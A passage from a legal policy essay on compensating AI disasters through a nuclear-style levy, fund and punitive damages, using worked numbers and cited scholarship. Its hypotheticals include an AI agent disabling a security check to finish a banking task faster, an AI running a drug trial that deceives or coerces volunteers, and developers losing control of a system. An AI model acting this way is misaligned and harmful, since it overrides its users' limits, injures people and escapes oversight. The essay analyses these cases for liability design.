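Having so few payers is a bigger weakness for the AI pool than for the nuclear plan. If a $20 billion levy were spread over 95 reactors, each would owe about $211 million, and losing one reactor's payment would reduce the total by about 1 percent, compared with about 17 percent for losing one of six developers. Some companies own many reactors, so the nuclear plan has fewer than 95 separate payers, but still far more than six.

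A reactor owner can also keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, unless regulators shut its own plants. An AI disaster might frighten customers away from every developer at once, while the developers still had to pay for computers they had ordered. The table shows how quickly the state's bill could grow if each developer's share were a fixed $3.3 billion:

| What happens | Developers pay | State pays |
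|---|---|---|
| All six pay in full | $20.0 billion | $39.5 billion |
| The responsible developer goes bankrupt before paying | $16.7 billion | $42.8 billion |
| It goes bankrupt, and two others fail after paying one of six yearly instalments | $11.1 billion | $48.4 billion |
| The six merge into three before the disaster | $10.0 billion | $49.5 billion |

Congress could instead make the remaining developers cover the missing shares. After one bankruptcy, the other five would owe $4 billion each, and after three, the other three would owe almost $6.7 billion each. This protects taxpayers if those developers can pay, but it could also push a struggling company into bankruptcy.

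Mergers are easier to deal with. The nuclear levy is charged per reactor, so two utilities that merge owe as much as they did separately. A levy on AI revenue or computing power would work the same way.

The yearly limit on nuclear premiums suits owners with steady income, but an AI developer's money could disappear within a few years of a disaster. Anthropic could easily have paid $3.3 billion at once in September 2026, but it might be unable to pay the last of six yearly instalments if its revenue had halved by then. The state should therefore collect an AI levy quickly, even if victims' claims take years to settle.

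### How to divide the levy

Equal shares are simple but would be far too large for a small company like Cohere, whose $3.3 billion bill would equal about 33 years of revenue at its 2025 rate.

Friedman would estimate each developer's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A hypothetical group of six developers can show how much the choice of measure matters. Two large companies each earn $70 billion a year from AI, two medium ones $28 billion each and two small ones $2 billion each. Each large company uses 25 percent of the group's training compute, each medium one 20 percent and each small one 5 percent. The small companies take fewer precautions, and each is three times as likely as a large or medium one to cause a disaster.

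| Basis for the $20 billion levy | Each large developer | Each medium developer | Each small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| AI revenue | $7.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Training compute | $5.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Measured risk | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

Of the possible bases for contributions, revenue is the easiest to measure and comes closest to what companies can pay. But it is a poor measure of safety, and a developer could train a dangerous model before selling anything. The developer could also publish a model for free and owe nothing.

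A levy based on compute would cover those models. Raw compute becomes a poorer guide as training gets more efficient, so Trout would multiply the number of operations by an official estimate of how efficiently the developer uses them. Developers would then have a reason to hide efficiency gains. Model size has the same weakness as raw compute, and Friedman warns that safety rules based on size could miss smaller models that become dangerous.

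Basing shares on measured risk gives the best incentive, because a developer can lower its share by taking precautions. In the example, though, each small company would owe three years of revenue, which it almost certainly could not pay. Nobody can yet reliably say that one developer is three times as dangerous as another, and companies would fight hard over their scores because billions of dollars would depend on them.

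A sensible compromise is to set developers' annual premiums according to risk and divide the levy after a disaster according to revenue. A $12 million premium instead of $4 million could still influence a small company's decisions without bankrupting it, and the levy would fall mainly on companies that could pay it.

### Paying before or after a disaster

Developers would probably prefer a levy to a fund, because a levy costs them nothing in a normal year. But the case for advance payment is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, because there are only six payers and their incomes could all fall at the same time.

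Developers could build up a $20 billion fund by together paying $2 billion a year for ten years. If a disaster happened at the end of the third year, the fund would hold only $6 billion plus interest. Congress would also have to decide whether a new developer should pay an entry fee, since the newcomer would otherwise benefit from money its competitors had saved.

Alternatively, each developer could put its $3.3 billion in government bonds from the start, under a law that reserved the money for victims. If the bonds paid 4 percent and the developer could have earned 10 percent by investing in its business, this would cost it $200 million a year. Catastrophe bonds for the same amount would cost $333 million to $467 million at Reti and Weil's prices. But catastrophe bonds would bring in new money from investors, while the government bonds would only protect money the developer already had.

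Paying into a fund in advance could weaken developers' incentive to care about their competitors' safety, because their own money is already gone. The law could address this by making developers refill the fund after a disaster, or by refunding part of what they paid if no disaster happens, as the American nuclear pool does.

The largest developers could afford to set money aside at once, while smaller ones could build up their shares over several years. Some of the levy would be unsecured at first, but most of the money would be available even if the industry collapsed.

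### What small developers would have to pay

Compulsory insurance could make it harder for new companies to compete. If $500 million of cover cost $10 million a year, a developer with $100 million of annual revenue would pay 10 percent of its revenue in premiums. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $68 billion a year in autumn 2026, would pay about 0.015 percent.

Trout replies that the high cost of training models already pushes the industry towards a few large companies, and that making everyone buy insurance spreads the risk and keeps premiums down. The first reply is weak, because the existing difficulty of entering the market is not a good reason to make it harder. The second is better, but only if insurers charge small developers in line with their risk.

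Exempting every small company would also be a mistake, since a start-up with 50 employees could release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. An exemption should depend on what a company's model can do. A start-up that adapts an older, weaker model for accounting could stay outside the scheme, while one that trains a frontier model would have to join, however little it earned. Lawmakers could subsidise the frontier start-up's premium without exempting it from inspection.

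### Whether developers should get a cap at all

Trout argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable and encourages useful technology. But insurers can limit their own policies, as with reactors, and developers are already investing heavily without a cap. A low cap would also work against the Trump administration's reliance on liability, which Eastland describes.

A cap could also rule out another way to deal with uninsurable disasters. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an escaped AI system does $10 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million, the expected cost of the larger disaster. This would punish the developer while it could still pay.

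Trout objects that punitive damages have never worked this way, that the awards might be unconstitutional, and that courts and juries would have to guess the probabilities. Those are serious problems, though the experts in Trout's yearly survey would be guessing too. The survey would at least produce one public estimate in advance, whereas two juries might estimate very different probabilities for the same incident.

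The case for a cap is much stronger for developers that did not cause the disaster. They can put pressure on a competitor but do not control it, and without a limit one company's mistake could ruin them all. A fixed maximum of $3.3 billion lets them plan for the cost and makes them more likely to stay solvent and pay it.

The developer that caused the disaster has no similar claim to protection. Suppose it still has $30 billion after the $60 billion loss. With the cap, it pays $3.3 billion and keeps $26.7 billion, while taxpayers owe $39.5 billion. If it had to pay all $30 billion before the state contributed, and its five competitors still paid $3.3 billion each, taxpayers would owe $12.8 billion and victims would still receive the full $60 billion.

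## Four AI disasters tested against a nuclear-style fund

In the $60 billion example, everyone agreed on what had happened, who was liable and what it had cost, but they might not after a real disaster. A nuclear-style fund needs an identifiable event to trigger it, one party to hold liable, a measurable loss, enough money, and a court open to the victims. The four hypothetical disasters below meet these conditions to very different degrees. Each uses the fund from the earlier example, with $0.5 billion of insurance, a levy of up to $20 billion on six developers, and federal money above that.

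| Disaster | One event? | One liable party? | Measurable loss? | Enough money? | Open court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disables a payment network | Yes, if the law counts linked failures together | Only if the law names one | Direct losses only | Yes, with government help | Yes |
| Criminals make a pathogen with a downloaded model | Yes, if investigators can trace it | The developer, if victims can prove the model mattered | Roughly | Not for a pandemic | Uncertain if the developer is abroad |
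| A fault harms people in many countries for years | Only if the law groups the injuries | The developer | Only with good records | Probably | Disputed |
| Developers lose control of an AI system | Perhaps | Nobody who can pay | No | No | Perhaps none |

### A payment network fails

Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to clear a backlog of failed payments. The agent switches off a security check to finish faster, and it corrupts the records of a national payment network. Shops cannot take cards for several days, and the losses total $40 billion.

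The closest nuclear comparison is a sudden release from one reactor. The time and place of the accident are clear, and under existing law the operator's cover pays. With similar rules for AI, insurance and the levy would together provide $20.5 billion, and the government would provide $19.5 billion.

Counting events is harder with software because copies of the agent might fail at twelve banks on different days, causing about $3.3 billion of losses each time. If these counted as twelve events, each would fall within the private layers, and insurers and developers would owe the whole $40 billion. If they counted as one, the government would owe $19.5 billion of that total. Lawmakers could settle this in advance by treating all failures with the same technical cause as one event.

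A reactor has one licensed operator, but this agent has at least three companies behind it: the bank that used it, the software firm that built it and the developer of the underlying model. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts such cases by how the user and the agent worked together. If the bank used the agent as a simple tool, ordinary product liability applies. If the bank and the agent planned the task together, the agent resembles a contractor or a professional adviser. If the agent drifted away from its task, Yao compares it to an employee. Employers are usually liable for an employee's small detours at work, but not for a "frolic" unrelated to the job. Victims can sue a human employee who goes on a frolic, but an AI agent has no money, so they would need a product liability claim against the software firm or the developer.

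Yao wants courts to use the log of the agent's interactions to find where the agent departed from its instructions. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) calls for records of how much each company's component contributed to the harm and what that company knew beforehand.

Juries might not follow such a careful analysis. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked ordinary people what had caused various harms. When the study divided an AI system into an agentic tool and the language model underneath, people saw the tool as more of a cause. A jury with the same instinct might put most of the blame on a small software firm that cannot pay.

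Channelling would solve this problem for victims. For the largest disasters, the law could name the frontier developer as the liable party, as nuclear law names the operator even when a valve maker is at fault. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, thinks that choosing the right party may be close to infeasible, because so many companies contribute to an AI system and the smaller ones could not bear the cost, but that seems too pessimistic for disasters of this size. A reactor operator controls its own plant, whereas the developer did not decide to give this agent access to the payment network, so the developer should be able to recover some of the money from a reckless bank.

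Measuring the loss would also be difficult. Most nuclear claims start from radiation, contamination or an evacuation, but a payment failure damages almost no property. A bakery that loses $3,000 of sales might win back $1,000 the next week when its regular customers return. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the wider economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. No fund of this size could pay for a recession, so the law would have to say which economic losses count.

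### A pathogen made with a downloaded model

Suppose a criminal group downloads an AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are free for anyone to copy. The group removes the model's safeguards, uses its advice to make a contagious pathogen, and releases the pathogen in a city.

The closest case in nuclear law is sabotage. The Paris and Vienna conventions make the operator pay even if it could not have stopped the saboteur. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder rule, under which nuclear operators are responsible for what others do if the operators' security was inadequate. It argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when someone misuses their models.

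A developer that publishes its model's weights has less control than a reactor owner, who can post guards, check visitors and shut the plant down. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop anyone from changing them. It is more like an operator that left fuel outside the gate for anyone to take. Publication is the last decision the developer controls, which is a good argument for making it strictly liable for publishing a dangerous model. Current American law is much more lenient. Noema argues that a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around the safeguards.

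Publishing the weights also destroys evidence. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Afterwards OpenAI told police that it had closed her ChatGPT account and that she had evaded the ban with a second one. The company has said it considered alerting police earlier but did not. According to Fortune (2026), the parents of a wounded girl allege that OpenAI had specific knowledge that the shooter was planning an attack. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that others have sued since, including thirty people who were at the shooting. These lawsuits rely heavily on what OpenAI could see. A downloaded model runs on the criminals' own computers, so the company would have no account to close and no record of what they asked.

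Even with those computers in hand, victims would have to show that the attack would have failed without the model. Suppose the group had a 20 percent chance of success without the model and a 30 percent chance with it. Since the attack succeeded, the chance that it would have failed without the model is one in three, which is too low to win an ordinary civil case. Victims could prove their claim only if the model more than doubled the group's chances. A fund could instead pay whenever investigators found that a frontier model had given substantial help, but developers would pay for some attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

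The money would run out quickly in a pandemic. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, a figure used in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with a law professor. At that value, the private layers would cover about 2,050 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than the federal government spends in a year. The private layers would provide $20,500 per death. The government could still help survivors, but it could not keep a promise to pay in full.

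### A fault that spreads for years

Suppose an AI model used by clinics and health apps in 40 countries recommends slightly wrong drug doses for people with kidney disease, and nobody notices for five years. By then 60,000 people have suffered losses averaging $200,000 each, or $12 billion in total. One fault could plausibly reach this many people because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments.

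The fund could cover this disaster, with each of the six developers owing about $1.9 billion after insurance. The difficulty is deciding whether the injuries count as a single event. Nuclear law can handle cancers that appear decades later because they all trace back to a release of radiation on a known date. If a court treated each country's injuries in each year as a separate event, there would be 200 events averaging $60 million, and a scheme with a $1 billion threshold would pay nothing. Some patients might also lose their claims before doctors found the fault if the time limit ran from the model's release, as nuclear limits run from the accident. The law would need to group injuries by their cause and start the time limit when somebody discovers that cause.

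Proving that an AI model caused an illness is like proving that radiation caused a cancer. Suppose 1,400 patients in one country suffer kidney failure, and 1,000 would have suffered it anyway. The chance that the model harmed any particular patient is 29 percent, which is too low for any of them to win. But AI can leave better evidence than radiation does. If records show that only 600 of the 1,400 received the faulty advice, the 400 extra cases must be among those 600. Each of the 600 then has a 67 percent chance of having been harmed by the model, which is enough to win.

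*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already deal with complicated causes in pollution and drug cases. It would judge the developer by the AI system's characteristics when it was deployed, and the user by how they used a system with those characteristics. A clinic that ignored a clear warning to check doses would bear more of the blame. Under channelling, the clinic and the developer could argue about how to divide the blame after the patients had been paid.

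All of this depends on someone keeping the records. Clinics may delete them to protect privacy, and a developer has a reason not to keep evidence against itself. Lawmakers could require companies to store the records securely, or could establish a presumption that the model caused the injury when a company has destroyed its records.

Nuclear treaties send all claims to the country where the accident happened. The operator, its assets and much of the damage are normally there too, within reach of the same court. With AI, these can be on different continents. The Tumbler Ridge families are suing in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. CP24 (2026) quotes their law firm as saying that Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and that the estates of murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. According to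 MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the witnesses and much of the evidence about causation are in Canada, where a California court cannot compel anyone to testify. Both sides have a reasonable argument, even though the dispute involves only two countries with similar legal systems.

A treaty could send every claim to the courts of the developer's home country, where the money to pay compensation would be. But a patient in Indonesia would then have to sue in California. If the patient sued at home instead, the judgment might be worthless unless the developer had assets there or American courts agreed to enforce it. Noema recommends treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

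Tran also describes a claims office that could pay the patients in all 40 countries under one set of rules. It would resemble the international programmes that compensated people for vaccine injuries during the Covid-19 pandemic without making them prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. Tran's main reservation is that a government-financed fund would leave taxpayers with the losses from products that AI companies develop mainly for profit. Developers could finance the office through the levy, but governments would still have to agree on the rules. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make that difficult.

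### When nobody is left to pay

In this scenario, developers lose control of an AI system, and it disrupts power, transport and food supplies across much of the world. Courts and governments survive in a milder version, though every developer is bankrupt, while the worst version leaves no survivors.

No reactor accident comes close to a disaster that threatens humanity's survival. Japan could pay Fukushima's victims because its economy was still working and banks would still lend to its government. Trout points out that in an existential disaster, governments are judgment-proof too, meaning they can't pay the damages they owe. Private insurance fails before governments do. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists the conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss.

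Compensation also means less as the harm gets worse. Money can rebuild a house or support the family of someone who died, but it cannot do anything for the dead person. When American courts set damages for a death, they usually leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it, which the law professor Gabriel Weil wants to change. After human extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so the only useful payments would be those that made developers more careful beforehand.

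### Weil's charge for near misses

When a small disaster reveals the danger of a larger one, Weil would also charge the developer for the larger one that might have happened. In his main example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would pay for their illnesses, and Weil would add punitive damages because the developer released a system that would deceive people and could not have been sure the deception would stay small.

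Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the average uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the developer trained or released the system.
- CP is this victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages that the system could be expected to cause.
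- EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. EA is the average of that measure across all injuries.

In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion. The second comes to $80 billion, counting only the eight billion people now alive, so N is $81 billion. If the drug trial harmed 300 people in the same way, with losses of $200,000 each, each person would be due $270 million in punitive damages on top of the $200,000. Weil would have part of the punitive damages go into a fund for AI safety.

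The formula includes its last term, EP, because a developer might remove the warning signs without removing the danger. For example, it could train the system never to lie to patients but leave it willing to lie to everyone else. If precautions that halve an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2, and each dollar of injury adds one-fifth as much in punitive damages.

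The arithmetic also depends on a warning coming first. If the system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing the drug trial injuries, a court would have to award $810 billion when they happened for the developer's expected cost to be $81 billion. The formula gives that award if CT is the expected harm, $6 million. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, $60 million, which would reduce the award to $81 billion and the expected cost to $8.1 billion.

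Weil accepts that the method fails if warnings are rare. According to Noema, if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. Weil thought in 2024 that the largest insurable loss was about $10 billion, so damages could cover $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With ten warnings per catastrophe, they could cover only 10,000 deaths. Covering extinction would require warnings to be eight million times as likely as extinction.

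### Trout's objections

The law is another obstacle. Punitive damages in America normally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed ordinary damages. In the drug trial, punitive damages would be 1,350 times as large as ordinary damages. Weil doubts that courts will change these rules on their own and thinks legislation is more likely to work.

Besides the constitutional problem and the guesswork described earlier, Trout doubts that courts would find many small accidents that reliably indicate the risk of a large one. The threat of liability would also give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and they might decide that hiring good lawyers was a safer investment than funding safety research.

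Weil replies that juries can guess wrong in individual cases as long as their awards match the risk on average. That would be a good answer for small awards, but a developer bankrupted by a large award pays less than the jury awarded. Suppose half of all juries would award nothing and the other half would award $162 billion. The average award would be $81 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion would pay only $50 billion on average.

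Weil's stronger reply is that a jury has to estimate how large the risk was, while a regulator who writes safety rules must also know how to reduce it.

Trout's alternative is the government fee on each training run. For the system in Weil's example, the fee would be $81 billion, more than half of the cash and credit Anthropic had in September 2026. Few developers could pay that, so the fee would work as a ban. If the only danger were a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 million, which most large developers could afford. Because the fee depends on the estimated risk, the experts who make the estimate would in effect decide whether the training could go ahead.

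### Permission before payment

If that decision is unavoidable, the government could make it openly by requiring developers to show that a system is safe enough before they train or release it. Some legal scholars want tort law, which covers lawsuits over injuries, mainly to fill gaps until there is proper regulation, but Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil argues elsewhere that no regulator knows which rules would make frontier AI safe, and that a worldwide ban on the most capable systems would be extremely hard to enforce.

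But a regulator can refuse permission until the developer shows that a system is safe, even if the regulator does not know how to make it safe. Weil would consider requiring this kind of approval, as is done for new drugs, if warnings turned out to be rare. Weil has also suggested that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a system might do and allow its release if an insurer agreed to cover that amount. This could work well for the payment network but not for loss of control, because no insurer could pay that claim.

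From the beginning, nuclear law required reactor owners to have a licence as well as insurance, and insured owners still had to follow the safety rules. A country that gave AI developers a fund and a liability cap without a licensing system would be copying only part of the nuclear model.

### The best reply for a fund

Supporters of a fund can reply that most AI disasters will probably leave survivors, courts and working governments. People harmed by a failed payment network or a faulty medical model would still need money, even though no fund could pay for extinction. A fund might also make the worst disasters less likely. If an insurer's engineers found that an agent could switch off a bank's security checks, they might have found a weakness that a more capable system could use to escape control. Trout and colleagues think loss of control is among the risks that will require purpose-built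 institutions, perhaps including a developers' mutual.

Reti and Weil add that catastrophe bonds could reveal danger even if nobody bought them. Investors who refused to buy at plausible prices might see more risk than developers or regulators had assumed. This could help in assessing the risk of a $100 billion cyberattack, but it would reveal much less about extinction, because investors have no reason to charge extra for a disaster that would make money worthless.

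The reply is convincing for disasters that people could recover from, and somewhat convincing for the others because the precautions overlap. It does not justify letting a developer use the fund as evidence that a system is safe. A company might set aside $3.3 billion for victims and still have no reliable way to control its next model, so the regulator should ignore the money when judging whether the model is safe.
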